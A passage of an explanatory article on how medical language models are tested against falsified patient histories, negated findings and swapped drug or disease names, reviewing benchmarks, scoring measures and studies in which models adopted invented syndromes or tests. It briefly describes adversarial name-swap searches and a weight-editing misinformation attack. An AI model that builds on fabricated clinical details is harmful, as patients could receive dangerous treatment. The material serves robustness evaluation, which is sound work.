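# Robustness of medical language models to falsified patient histories, negated findings and swapped drug or disease names

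## What is changed in these tests, and what should a good model do?

A medical language model is a large language model (a program trained on a vast body of text to continue or answer what a user types) that people use for questions about health. Some are general-purpose, such as the GPT models behind ChatGPT. Others were trained further on medical text. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how such models behave when their input changes, names MedGemma and OpenBioLLM as two medical families that researchers can run and test themselves. The user describes a patient, and the model returns a diagnosis, a treatment or a warning.

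The patient description given to a model can be wrong because a clerk entered an allergy in the wrong chart, a dictation program dropped a "no", or a medication list used a brand name where the doctor wrote the generic one. To study robustness to such errors, researchers take a question with a known answer, make one deliberate and recorded change to the text (a perturbation), and compare the model's output before and after.

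### The exam questions behind most tests

Testers usually start from exam questions because each comes with an agreed answer. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, one of two collections that testers often use. Its English part holds 12,723 questions from United States medical licensing exams and mock tests, each with one right option and three wrong ones. Many questions open with a vignette, a short written description of a patient. The questions average about 117 tokens (roughly, words).

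A sample question from Jin and colleagues shows why negation matters so much in this material. A 27-year-old man has pain on urination. He denies visible blood in his urine and pelvic pain, and he has no rash, no tenderness over the kidneys, no glucose or protein in the urine, and a negative urine culture. He does have white blood cells in his urine and a recent unprotected sexual encounter, and the answer is chlamydia. Without the negations, the absent symptoms and findings would read as present, and the question would describe a different clinical picture.

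The other collection, *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022), is much larger and has much shorter questions. It contains 193,155 questions in 21 subjects, taken from mock tests and from AIIMS PG and NEET PG, two entrance exams for postgraduate medical training in India. The average question is under 13 tokens long, which leaves little room for a patient history to falsify. The collection is better suited to tests that swap names, because 22.49% of the answers in a sample that Pal and colleagues sorted by hand were drug names. They also ran a spelling checker and a grammar tool over the whole collection, so a score on the original questions doesn't measure how well a model handles misspelled input. *Medmarks* (2026), a recent suite of medical benchmarks, still includes *MedMCQA* among its datasets. Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in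 large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks*, swapped drug and disease names in both collections.

Jin and colleagues' best system in 2020 answered 36.7% of the English MedQA questions correctly. Two years later, Pal and colleagues reported 47% on their own question set, against about 90% for the strongest human candidates. Bang's 2025 systematic review says that language models now routinely exceed human performance on licensing exams, but that their value in practice remains poorly characterised. A high score on the original text is now common, and it doesn't show which parts of the vignette the model used. Changing those parts one at a time is a way to find out.

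### One patient, seven changes

Take this vignette, which is invented, as are all its variants:

> A 54-year-old woman has had a fever and a productive cough for three days. A chest X-ray shows consolidation in the right lower lobe. Six years ago she had an anaphylactic reaction to penicillin. Her doctor proposes amoxicillin. What is the most likely diagnosis, and is amoxicillin a safe choice for her?

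Consolidation is lung tissue that has filled with fluid and cells, the typical X-ray sign of pneumonia. Anaphylaxis is a sudden, whole-body allergic reaction that can kill. Amoxicillin belongs to the penicillin family. The right answer is therefore that she probably has pneumonia but amoxicillin is not safe for her, so the doctor should pick an antibiotic from another family.

| Change | What the vignette now contains | Right behaviour |
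|---|---|---|
| Typo | "amoxicilin" | Keep the answer |
| Brand name | "Amoxil" in place of "amoxicillin" | Keep the answer; it is the same drug |
| Another antibiotic | "doxycycline" in place of "amoxicillin" | Change the safety half: doxycycline is not a penicillin, so her reaction does not rule it out |
| Finding negated | "A chest X-ray shows no consolidation" | Change the diagnosis half: pneumonia has lost its main support and bronchitis is now likelier. Keep the warning about amoxicillin |
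| Invented syndrome added | "She also has Kestrel–Odum syndrome" | Object and ask: no such syndrome is known. Keep the warning |
| False history added | "No drug allergies" at the end, with the anaphylaxis sentence still in place | Object and ask: both statements cannot be true, and nobody should give her amoxicillin until someone has checked |
| False history substituted | "No drug allergies" instead of the anaphylaxis sentence | Accept amoxicillin; nothing in the text speaks against it |

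Adding a typo or using a brand name is a meaning-preserving change, so the correct answer stays the same. Negating the X-ray finding is a meaning-changing change, so the correct answer may differ. The last three rows contain a falsified detail, which is an untrue statement about the patient, and the best response is often to give neither the old answer nor a new one.

Someone with medical knowledge has to decide, case by case, what the correct answer is after an edit, because the same kind of edit can change the answer or leave it as it was. Replacing amoxicillin with doxycycline is a type-consistent substitution, in which one biomedical entity (a named thing in medicine, here a drug) takes the place of another of the same kind. This substitution reverses the answer about safety. Replacing amoxicillin with ampicillin is also type-consistent, but the answer stays the same because ampicillin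 is a penicillin too. Negating the X-ray finding changes only half of the answer.

Careful studies spend much of their effort on that step. For *MamaBench* (2026), a set of diagnostic cases in maternal and child health, experts wrote each case and then altered the fewest details that would shift the diagnosis: a different symptom, greater severity, another risk factor, a change in timing, an added illness. Clinicians then reviewed whether the diagnosis really had moved. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) had the opposite problem of proving that a reworded question still meant the same. Its researchers used several automatic classifiers to check that each version implied the other, had two language models judge the survivors, and gave the final audit to a clinical expert. (They then tested 16 open models, general and medical, and found no consistent advantage for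 the medical ones.)

Without such checks, an edit meant to be harmless can damage the question itself. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) reports a MedQA case in which rewording the names of diagnostic tests and the terms in the answers disrupted the match between the question and its options. A wrong answer in such a case is hard to interpret, because the model may have failed to connect two names for the same thing, or the edit may have made the question harder for anyone to answer.

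### When a model cannot be at fault

The last two rows of the table both use the words "no drug allergies", but the right behaviour differs. In one, the vignette still includes the sentence about anaphylaxis, so the text contains evidence of a conflict. In the other, the tester has deleted that sentence, and the text is word for word what a doctor would write about a woman who truly has no allergies. Neither a model nor a doctor who had only this text could tell the allergic woman from the one without allergies, so the same output is right for both. If a tester marks amoxicillin as an error for the allergic woman, the tester must also mark it as an error for the woman without allergies, for whom it is the correct answer.

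It seems reasonable to expect a prescriber to confirm allergies before giving any penicillin, and a model does little harm by adding "provided the allergy record is right". But this advice applies whether the record is true or false, so it cannot separate robust models from fragile ones. A model that also questioned the fever, the X-ray and the woman's age would be useless. Catching a plausible falsehood that nothing in the input contradicts is a job for whoever keeps the records, or for a system that can look up a second source. A test of the model alone should either leave such cases out or score the answer that fits the text as correct.

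### Why an unchanged answer can be the wrong one

*Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes robustness in general as the consistency of a model's predictions when the data shift. But a test that gives a point whenever the answer stays the same can rank a worse model above a better one, because some changes to the input should change the answer. Suppose the test has 100 vignettes with a new typo and 100 in which a negated finding has changed the correct diagnosis. A model that ignores the word "no" gives its old answer every time and scores 200 out of 200. A better model that keeps its answer on 97 of the typo cases and correctly changes it on 90 of the negated ones scores only 107.

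Restricting the score to cases where the correct answer stays the same solves this problem. Xian and colleagues do this themselves when they define robustness for single cases in terms of "label-preserving changes". *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) likewise counts how often a model's diagnosis changes when researchers insert repeated, irrelevant or paraphrased evidence. Fewer changes are better because the true diagnosis stays the same.

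Meaning-changing changes need a score of their own. *MamaBench* defines the failure precisely and calls it diagnostic fixation. Write $x_b$ for the base case with true diagnosis $y_b$, $x_c$ for the altered case with true diagnosis $y_c$, and $f$ for the model. Fixation occurs when

$$f(x_b) = y_b, \quad f(x_c) = y_b, \quad y_c \neq y_b.$$

In words, the model was right about the first patient and repeated that diagnosis for a second patient who has something else.

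Another safeguard is to give credit only when a model answers both questions in a pair correctly. *Worse than Random?* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2024) matches each "yes" question about a medical image with a question about something absent from the image, so that the answer is "no". A model that always answers "yes" gets half of the single questions right and none of the pairs. LLaVA-Med-v1, a medical model for images and text, got 52.26% of single questions right but only 17.90% of pairs, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing. GPT-4o got 76.31% of single questions and 55.60% of pairs. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages should not be applied to current systems, but the reason for scoring in pairs still holds.

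### Four measures

Accuracy drop is a model's accuracy on the original cases minus its accuracy on the changed ones. If a model answers 80 of 100 original cases correctly and 66 of their changed versions, the drop is 14 percentage points.

Attack success rate is the share of originally correct answers that become wrong after the change. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before the change. Afterward, 20 of those 80 answers are wrong, while 6 answers that had been wrong are correct. The attack success rate is 20 ÷ 80 = 25%, but accuracy drops by only 14 points because the 6 newly correct answers offset some of the 20 new errors. Xian, Lee and colleagues likewise count an attack as successful only if the model was right before the swap.

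The two measures can rank different models first. *LLM Robustness Against Misinformation in Biomedical Question Answering* (2024) reported both, along with plain accuracy under attack, for Gemma, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Mixtral, and the most robust model depended on the measure. Those models are two years old, but the same can happen with any models, because the measures have different denominators and a model that starts with low accuracy has little to lose.

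Neither measure deals well with a model that objects to false input. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* reports a case in which a weakly related false claim moved three of four models from "yes" to "maybe" on a question whose answer was "yes". Plain accuracy marks that "maybe" wrong, just as it would a "no". When the input is false, the tester needs to know whether the model relied on the falsehood or questioned it.

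Adoption means that the model treats a false statement as true and builds on it. If 100 vignettes mention Kestrel–Odum syndrome and the model gives advice on managing it in 60 of them, the adoption rate is 60%. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) used a similar rule: they put fabricated details into clinical prompts and counted a case as a hallucination, their term for adoption, if the model elaborated on the detail. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples of these details: a laboratory test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". Invented terms make responses fairly easy to score. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) included 45 questions about non-existent things in a 100-question orthodontics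 test, so any substantive elaboration on these was unsupported by design.

A false alarm is the reverse error, in which the model rejects or doubts a true statement. If the model questions the penicillin reaction in 15 of 100 vignettes where the reaction is real and nothing contradicts it, the false alarm rate is 15%. Measuring this rate requires a second set of vignettes with true statements in place of the false ones. For the invented syndrome, a good control would be a real one that sounds just as obscure, such as Kounis syndrome, in which an allergic reaction triggers a coronary event. If a study reports only adoption, a model that objects to everything gets a perfect score of 0%, even though its false alarm rate is 100%.

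### Slips and attacks

A vignette may wrongly state "no drug allergies" because a nurse ticked the wrong box, or because somebody edited the record to get a particular prescription. A good model should respond the same way in both cases, since the text is identical. Xian, Baker and colleagues distinguish natural robustness, which concerns ordinary variation in data, from adversarial robustness, which concerns manipulation. They add that the two are increasingly hard to separate, because text deleted by accident can mislead a model just as text deleted on purpose can.

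Whether a test simulates accidents or attacks affects how the tester should choose the changes and how to read the result. Accidents are more or less random, so the relevant figure is the average failure rate over the errors that clinics actually make. An attacker looks for the worst case. Suppose a model fails on one substituted drug name in 100. A random mix-up then causes a failure about 1% of the time, but an attacker who can try 300 names has about a 95% chance of finding a failure, if each name independently has that 1% chance. Xian, Lee and colleagues had more than 1,000 candidate names for each substitution. The success rate of such a search doesn't estimate how often a doctor's slip would do harm, and a model that rarely fails on random slips can still be vulnerable to someone searching for a failure.

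### Where the three-part grouping comes from

One sentence in a 2025 comment by Xian, Baker and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* lists falsified histories, negated findings and swapped names as existing ways to induce errors with altered text, citing one study for each. The comment's main proposal is that testers decide in advance which situations a system must handle for a given task.

Two of the three citations fit loosely. The one for misinformation about a patient's history is to Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, who planted false medical facts by altering about 1.1% of a model's weights and did not falsify any patient's history. The one for negated findings is to Yan and colleagues, who asked about features that were not in the images, which is quite different from inserting "no" into a written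 report. The citation for swapped names does fit. It is to the 2024 study by Xian, Lee and colleagues, which shares its first and last authors with the comment. All three changes are worth testing, but the sentence and its citations are weak evidence that models fail in all three ways. The experiment by Omar and colleagues is much more relevant to false patient histories.

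## What happens when the patient's history contains something false?

How well a model can deal with a false statement about a patient depends on what there is to give the falsehood away. An invented syndrome conflicts with medical knowledge, so a model that knows enough medicine could spot it in a single sentence. A wrong allergy entry may conflict with another line of the same record. A plausible entry that conflicts with nothing leaves no trace in the text, and the most anyone can ask of a model is that it check the facts that matter. (Untrue claims about medicine itself, which Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that models can repeat from realistic hospital notes, are a separate problem.)

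### Things that do not exist

The experiment by Omar and colleagues, which *Communications Medicine* published in August 2025, tested invented details directly. The team prepared 300 vignettes, had physicians check them, and put one fabricated detail in each: a laboratory test, a physical or radiological sign, or a medical condition. The vignettes came in short and long versions with identical medical content. Six models answered under three conditions:

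- standard settings;
- a prompt with an added warning. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes it as a one-line caution that the information provided might be inaccurate;
- temperature zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each next word, and at zero the model takes the most probable word every time.

This produced 5,400 outputs, which is 300 × 6 × 3. The total isn't doubled for the two lengths, so the 300 probably counts short and long versions separately.

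Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) reports that an output counted as adoption if it endorsed the fabricated detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. It counted as a success if the model expressed uncertainty, flagged the detail as possibly wrong, or never mentioned it. Counting silence as a success is generous. If a dictation program has garbled the name of a real syndrome, a model that skips the garbled word avoids building on a fiction, but it also drops a real diagnosis, and the doctor never learns that there was anything to correct. For the woman with pneumonia and "Kestrel–Odum syndrome", silence would pass this test even though the model should object and ask.

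At standard settings, the six models adopted the false detail in 66% of cases on average. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, 53%, and the model that Medical Economics calls Distilled-DeepSeek had the highest, more than 80%. Omar and colleagues give a range of 50% to 82% "across models and prompting methods", but this can only cover runs without the warning, because GPT-4o's rate with the warning was 23%.

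Setting the temperature to zero brought no significant improvement. This makes sense if the most probable continuation of a question about a made-up sign is an explanation of that sign, because removing randomness would then only make the model give that explanation more consistently. Models had slightly higher odds of adopting the fabricated detail from short vignettes than from long ones. Perhaps the detail stands out more with less text around it, but the experiment didn't test why, and the effect is too small to support much advice on prompt writing.

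The warning made a much bigger difference, though its effect varied by model. The table below includes later GPT-5 results from *New Model, Old Risks?*, a preprint by many of the same researchers (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | Adoption without the warning | Adoption with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| Mean of the other five (calculated from the rows above) | about 69% | about 48% |
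| GPT-5, later run | 65% | 7.67% |

Warning the models that the input might be wrong reduced the mean error rate by a third. GPT-4o's rate fell by more than half, but the other five models still adopted the invented detail about half the time. Eyal Klang, a senior author, overstated the mean reduction in the Mount Sinai announcement when he described the warning as "cutting those errors nearly in half".

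Without the warning, GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o, but with it GPT-5 did far better than any result from the first experiment. A rate of 7.67% matches 23 adoptions in 300 runs, so the rerun probably used 300 cases again. With that many, the 12-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4o is hard to attribute to chance. One possible explanation is that GPT-5 usually detects that the term is unfamiliar but by default answers as though the user must be right. If so, the weakness lies mostly in how the model responds after detecting an unfamiliar term, and a sentence in the prompt can fix much of it.

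The same numbers could also mean that the warning made GPT-5 suspicious of every rare term, including real ones. The test can't rule this out, because all 300 vignettes in the original design contained a fabrication and the score concerned only that fabrication. Checking would require a control set with real but obscure conditions, such as Kounis syndrome, under the same warning. Without that control, the 7.67% figure is good evidence that a warning reduces adoption of fabricated details, but not evidence about whether it also makes the model doubt real conditions.

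The models are also old. *Large Language Models Are Highly Vulnerable to Adversarial Hallucination Attacks* (2025), the preprint of the original study, entered a public index on March 20, 2025, so all six models predate that date. GPT-5, released in August 2025, appears to be the newest model for which a direct repeat of the study has been published. The two GPT results point in different directions depending on the prompt, so they don't show a trend that can be extended to the models of late 2026.

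*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a scoping review, classifies this test as not mimicking the real world and gives "Intentional Misrepresentation" as the reason. That seems a fair description of the method, since doctors don't usually invent syndromes, but nonexistent terms do get into medical text by accident, through typing errors and misheard dictation. The 66% adoption rate means that a model will probably adopt a nonsense term when one appears, but the test doesn't measure how often such terms appear. The team plans to repeat the work on real, de-identified records, which might help estimate this.

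### Is explaining an invented syndrome as bad as acting on it?

Suppose one model describes the fictitious Kestrel–Odum syndrome as a rare inherited immune disorder, then recommends the antibiotic it would have recommended anyway. Another gives the same explanation and adds a month of steroids. Omar and colleagues would count each reply as one adoption, even though only the second adds a treatment that could directly harm the patient.

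To compare how serious these failures are, Allaf and Ozcan put their 100 orthodontic questions to GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B in May and June 2026. They sorted the unsupported content in the answers by what would happen if a clinician relied on it. A made-up treatment protocol could change the patient's treatment. A made-up bracket system wastes time, because nobody can buy it. A reference that nobody can find makes the answer hard to check but doesn't change the advice.

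Of 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained unsupported content, but only 65 (13.0%) contained unsupported content that could change treatment. Much of the gap comes from citations, which have little to do with false input. A fairer comparison here uses only the 225 answers to the 45 questions that named something nonexistent. Even if all 65 answers with serious errors were in this group, the serious error rate would be 29%. Of the 225 answers, 98 (44%) described a nonexistent appliance without hedging.

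The ranking of models also changed. Across the five models, the share of answers with any unsupported content ranged from 73% to 100%, but the share with serious errors ranged only from 10% to 16%. The serious errors clustered on particular questions, with an intra-class correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean that the question alone decided the outcome). Serious errors therefore depended much more on which false detail the tester chose than on which model answered. This is a reason for caution about any single adoption rate, since a different mix of invented tests, signs and conditions could change it.

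Allaf and Ozcan defined the severity categories behind these figures themselves, after the primary analysis, and they call the exercise exploratory. Their automatic rules also kept any answer with a hedging phrase out of the serious category, even if it described a fictional protocol at length and then added "evidence is limited". The questions were about orthodontics, and most had no patient history to falsify.

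Still, the distinction between acting on a false detail and only accepting it in the explanation seems right, and a tester could build it into a vignette study with fairly little extra work. They would run each vignette several times with the invented detail and several times without it, because a model's plan can vary from run to run. The model acted on the detail if the recommended drugs, tests or referrals differ consistently between the two sets, and only accepted it if nothing but the explanation differs.

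Going along with the false detail is the lesser failure, but it can still cause harm. A doctor who types a garbled name and gets back a fluent paragraph about it has lost the best chance to notice the mistake. If the paragraph then goes into the notes, the next reader will see the typing error as a documented diagnosis with a description.

### Records that contradict themselves

With an invented syndrome, the model has to know that something is missing from medicine. With a contradiction, it has to put two parts of the record side by side. The main collection for testing this is *MEDEC* (2024), in which the clinical notes are either correct or contain a planted error. *Medmarks* gives its size as 3,848 texts, with errors of five types: diagnosis, management, treatment, pharmacotherapy and causal organism (the microbe responsible for an infection). A model has three jobs:

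1. Decide whether the note contains an error.
2. If so, find the sentence that contains it.
3. Rewrite that sentence correctly.

Some of the notes are correct, so a tester can compute a false alarm rate as well as a detection rate. The invented-detail test doesn't allow this.

*MEDEC* concludes that recent models performed well but that doctors still outperformed them. Those models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about whether doctors would beat the models of 2026. It does show that people could do the task using only the text, and that the 2024 models missed errors a careful reader could catch.

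Many of these errors differ from the two clashing allergy statements in the pneumonia vignette. A reader needs hardly any medical knowledge to see that "no drug allergies" conflicts with "anaphylactic reaction to penicillin", but recognizing a wrong diagnosis requires knowing which findings would support it and noticing that the note describes others. Treatment errors differ even more, because the history may contain nothing false. If the pneumonia note ended "The doctor prescribed amoxicillin", that sentence might accurately record a bad decision, and a model that flagged it would have found a mistake in the care. A high score on this collection would therefore show that a model can check a note against medical knowledge, which is useful, but not how well it detects contradictions within a record.

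Each note also contains at most one error, which *MEDIC* (2024), an evaluation framework that uses about 600 of the notes, calls a limitation. A real chart can easily contain several errors, and they can support one another. For example, a wrong allergy entry copied into three later notes looks better supported than the correct original. *MedErrBench* (2026) argues that research on error detection relies too heavily on this one English collection, which has a narrow range of error types. Its own collection has 2,506 texts, which *MedGuards* (2026) breaks down as 1,024 in English, 1,000 in Chinese and 482 in Arabic.

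Patients' explanations of their symptoms can also conflict with the symptoms themselves. In *AI-MASLD Metabolic Dysfunction and Information Steatosis of Large Language Models*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2025) wrote 20 short tasks in which a patient talks to a doctor. In four of them, the patient offers a reassuring explanation that the symptoms don't support. Two physicians, each with more than ten years of experience, scored every output from 0 (best) to 4 (worst) without knowing which model had produced it. (The paper's title compares a model overloaded with messy speech to a fatty liver.)

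| What the patient believes | What does not fit | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 | DeepSeek 3.1 | Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My diabetes is under excellent control | Hunger at night, blurred vision, itching | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| My blood pressure is fine | Dizziness on waking, snoring with pauses in breathing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| It's my stomach again, and the tablets help | Food sticking in the throat, weight loss | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
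| It's a cough left over from a virus | A long flight, a swollen leg, tiredness on the stairs | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total penalty, out of 16** | | **7** | **4** | **1** | **3** |

The third patient has warning signs of oesophageal cancer, and the fourth may have a blood clot that has travelled from the leg to the lungs. Accepting either patient's explanation could be fatal. Shen and colleagues report that GPT-4o failed badly on the third case and gave no urgent alert.

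These scores are not detection rates, because the scale penalizes wordiness as well as error. A score of 2 can mean that the model missed the conflict, or that it found the conflict but answered at too much length. The paper criticizes the answers to the diabetes case mainly for being verbose and diffuse. A score of 0 or 1 requires at least partial recognition of the problem, so the 12 of 16 outputs with those scores give a lower bound on detection. Three of the other four outputs came from GPT-4o. With only four cases and four models, the scores support little more than this.

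The results are also better than the paper's description of fragile logic suggests. Contradiction detection was the second-best of its five categories, with an average penalty of 3.75 out of 16, compared with 9.00 for picking out the important symptoms from a rambling story.

Some of these contradictions aren't strictly contradictions. A man can have normal blood pressure at home in the daytime and also stop breathing in his sleep, so everything the second patient reports might be true, and any error would be in the conclusion he draws. These cases test whether a model defers to a patient's self-diagnosis. That is important, but a model could do well on them and still overlook two incompatible lines in a medication list.

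A more basic limit of both studies is that they tell the model what to look for. Shen and colleagues wrote "identify any contradictions" into the prompt of all four cases, and the models in *MEDEC* are told to find errors. A doctor who asks whether amoxicillin is a safe choice gives no such hint. The large effect of a one-line warning on invented details suggests that these hints matter, so I expect detection rates to be lower in ordinary use than in either study.

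A closer test would keep the ordinary question and not point out the contradiction. The model could respond in three ways to the version of the pneumonia vignette that contains both allergy statements. It may warn against amoxicillin because of the anaphylaxis and ignore the later line, which keeps the woman safe today but leaves the false entry in her record. It may follow the later line and approve the drug, which could kill her. Or it may flag the conflict between the two lines and request clarification. Scoring only the safety of the advice would not distinguish the first response from the third. The tester should also swap the order of the two statements, in case the model simply follows whichever comes last, and include vignettes where the statements agree, to catch false alarms.

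### Plausible falsehoods

In the version where "no drug allergies" replaces the sentence about anaphylaxis, no model could detect the change from the text. The best reply is then something like "Amoxicillin is a reasonable choice, provided she has never reacted to a penicillin. Please confirm that with her before she takes it." This shows the doctor where an error would do the most damage, and the doctor, unlike the model, can ask the woman.

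Tests should measure how well a model chooses what to ask about. A reminder to verify all information would be useless because it doesn't tell the doctor where to start. A fact can be defined as decisive if some plausible alternative to it would change the correct advice. Her allergy status is decisive for the choice of amoxicillin, and the consolidation on the X-ray is decisive for the diagnosis. Whether she has coughed for three days or four is not decisive for either.

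Clinicians could list the decisive facts for each vignette before testing. Write $D$ for that list and $N$ for the facts that the model asks the user to confirm. Two fractions then describe the reply:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|N \cap D|}{|D|}, \qquad \text{relevance} = \frac{|N \cap D|}{|N|}.$$

Suppose a vignette states eight facts and two of them, including an allergy, are decisive. A model that asks only about the allergy has 50% coverage and 100% relevance. A model that asks the doctor to confirm all eight facts has 100% coverage but only 25% relevance, and a busy doctor will soon stop reading its questions. The decisive facts should also be weighted differently. Asking about a penicillin reaction takes a few seconds and can prevent a death, so omitting that question should lower the score more than omitting one about a finding that a follow-up visit would correct.

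A second turn of the conversation would show whether the model uses the reply. In half of the cases, the tester answers that the woman remembers collapsing after a penicillin injection six years ago, and the model should withdraw amoxicillin. In the other half, she confirms that she has taken penicillins without trouble, and the model should stand by its advice. The text now contains evidence either way, so adoption and false alarms can be measured again. Omar and colleagues and Shen and colleagues report scores from single replies, and expressing general uncertainty would have been enough to pass the test of invented details. In this test, that would not count unless the model also named the allergy.

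## Do models notice when a finding is negated?

One short negating word can reverse the meaning of a statement about a patient. Clinical text contains many such words because doctors record what they looked for and did not find.

Doctors record the absence of a finding in many ways. "Denies chest pain" reports what the patient said, and "no effusion" reports that the radiologist saw no fluid around the lung. "Pulmonary embolism ruled out" means the doctors suspected a clot in the lung, tested for it and rejected it. "Pneumonia, resolved" means the patient had the disease and has recovered, so it is absent today but still belongs in her history. Some notes record an absence without a negative word. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) gives the examples of "NAD", short for "no abnormality detected", and "normal chest x-ray scan".

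### Which words does the "no" cover?

The scope of a negation is the stretch of text it applies to. In "no fever, chills or chest pain", the scope covers all three symptoms. In "no fever but a productive cough", it ends at "but", and a reader who extends it further will wrongly take the cough to be absent. NegEx, a widely used older program, looks for cue words such as "no" and "denies" and finds their scope with fixed patterns. Kocaman, Gul and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Negation Detection* that, in one collection of hospital notes, 95% of the words relevant to a finding's negation lay within 9 words before the finding and 15 after it.

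Real sentences often combine negation with other qualifications. Stinard (2026), in *ClinicalBench*, gives an example that begins "patient denies chest pain, sister had MI at 45" and ends with a plan to consider a statin if the patient's lipids stay high. The patient has no chest pain, the sister had the heart attack (MI), and the statin is only a possibility. The patient does have high lipids, although the sentence mentions them only in passing.

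Tests of negation measure at least three skills. Suppose the pneumonia vignette says "no consolidation":

- **Labelling the finding as absent.** Asked "Does the X-ray show consolidation?", the model should say no.
- **Letting the absence change the answer.** Asked for the likeliest diagnosis, it should move from pneumonia towards bronchitis.
- **Resisting a question that presupposes the finding.** Asked "How long will the consolidation take to clear?", it should reply that the X-ray showed none.

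A model could recognize that a finding is negated without taking this into account in its diagnosis. For example, it might correctly say that there is no consolidation but still diagnose pneumonia because the fever and productive cough fit.

### Labelling a finding as absent

Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *BRIDGE*, tested 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from real clinical text. In one task, ClinicalNotes-UPMC, the model receives a sentence and a concept, and only has to answer "yes" if the sentence affirms the concept or "no" if the sentence negates it. Physicians labelled the task's 2,376 phrases and sentences, which come from 120 reports at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. In a second task, in Spanish, the model identifies the negating word and its scope. This task uses NUBes, which *A Survey of Spanish Clinical Language Models* (2023) describes as the biggest negation collection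 for Spanish clinical text, with 29,682 sentences from a private hospital.

Wu and colleagues report averages for whole task types, which are a poor measure of how well models handle negation. The model gpt-oss-120B had the best classification average without worked examples in the prompt, at 70.9. But that average also covers tasks such as predicting whether a patient will die in hospital, which is probably much harder than recognizing a negated finding.

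Kocaman and colleagues give a more direct result. Their data, the 2010 i2b2 collection, has six labels instead of two:

| Label | Example | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The patient became hypoxic (short of oxygen) overnight | 8,622 |
| Absent | No evidence of diarrhoea during the stay | 2,594 |
| Possible | A stroke, likely from a clot in the carotid artery | 652 |
| Hypothetical | Tablets to take if pain occurs | 445 |
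| Conditional | Short of breath after one flight of stairs | 148 |
| Someone else's | The patient's mother had a heart attack | 131 |

With these proportions, a program that labels every finding "present" is right 68% of the time. A program that calls every absent finding present but makes no other mistake scores 79%. GPT-4o scored 90.1%, so it must have recognised many of the absences. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 96.2% after further training on this task.

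The comparison probably makes the smaller model look better than it is. Kocaman and colleagues work for John Snow Labs, which makes the software they were testing. The i2b2 rules also forbid sending the notes to cloud services, so the team disguised the medical terms before giving the notes to GPT-4o, which may have made its task harder. Still, labelling looks like the easiest of the three skills, and models from 2024 were already fairly good at it.

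A correct label helps only if it reaches the model that answers the question. Many systems that work with long charts first retrieve the relevant facts and then pass those to the model. Stinard argues that this step often strips away the context, so that "patient denies" becomes indistinguishable from "patient has". He built a system that keeps a label on every fact, and tested it with 400 questions about 43 real patients, using Claude Opus 4.6 and five other models. Keeping the labels did not raise overall accuracy by itself. Accuracy rose only when the system also chose facts to suit the type of question, for example by leaving out resolved conditions when the question was about the patient's current state. With both features, it beat ordinary retrieval by 8.84 percentage points. (A larger gain of 22 points, which two outside physicians judged on 50 questions, is over a model that saw none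 of the patient's records.)

The 8.84-point gain combines results from eight kinds of question, only one of which tests negation. Stinard also built the system, wrote the test and audited it, and he judged 56% of the automatically generated reference answers he checked to be defective. In eight questions, the answer key attributed a relative's disease to the patient, a mistake the test was meant to catch. The study is a good reason to inspect the retrieval step when a chart-based system overlooks a negated finding, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

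### Letting the absence change the answer

In *CLINIC*, Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) add a risk factor to a clinical description, such as a family history or a second illness, and then negate its influence in the question. They expect the model to answer as if the risk factor had never appeared. The score is the similarity in meaning between the model's answers to the original and changed versions. In widely used languages such as English and Chinese, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.781, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.765 and MMed-Llama, a medical model, 0.657. In Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali, the same models scored 0.743, 0.735 and 0.573, respectively.

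A similarity measure may rate "Amoxicillin is safe for her" and "Amoxicillin is not safe for her" as close because they differ by one word, even though only one of them can be correct. Two correct answers can also be worded very differently, so a score of 0.781 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar a model's answers are when it gets the same question twice.

The design is also logically flawed, because Ghosh and colleagues describe the changed input as "a & b & ~b" and treat it as equivalent to "a" alone. A text that asserts something and then denies it is contradictory. A careful model might reasonably respond by asking which version is true, and the test would penalise that response.

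*SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) measures correctness. In its test, NLI4CT-P, the model reads part of a breast cancer trial report and decides whether a short statement follows from the report or contradicts it. The researchers then altered the statements. For example, they changed "The primary trial intervention protocol lasts a total of 14 days" to "lasts 2 weeks", which keeps the meaning, and to "spans an entire year", which contradicts the report.

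Two scores separate these cases. Write $f(x_b)$ for the model's answer to the original statement and $f(x_c)$ for its answer to the altered one, with 1 for "follows" and 0 for "contradicts". Then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum |f(x_b) - f(x_c)|$$

over the $N$ pairs in which the correct answer changed and the model was right about the original, and

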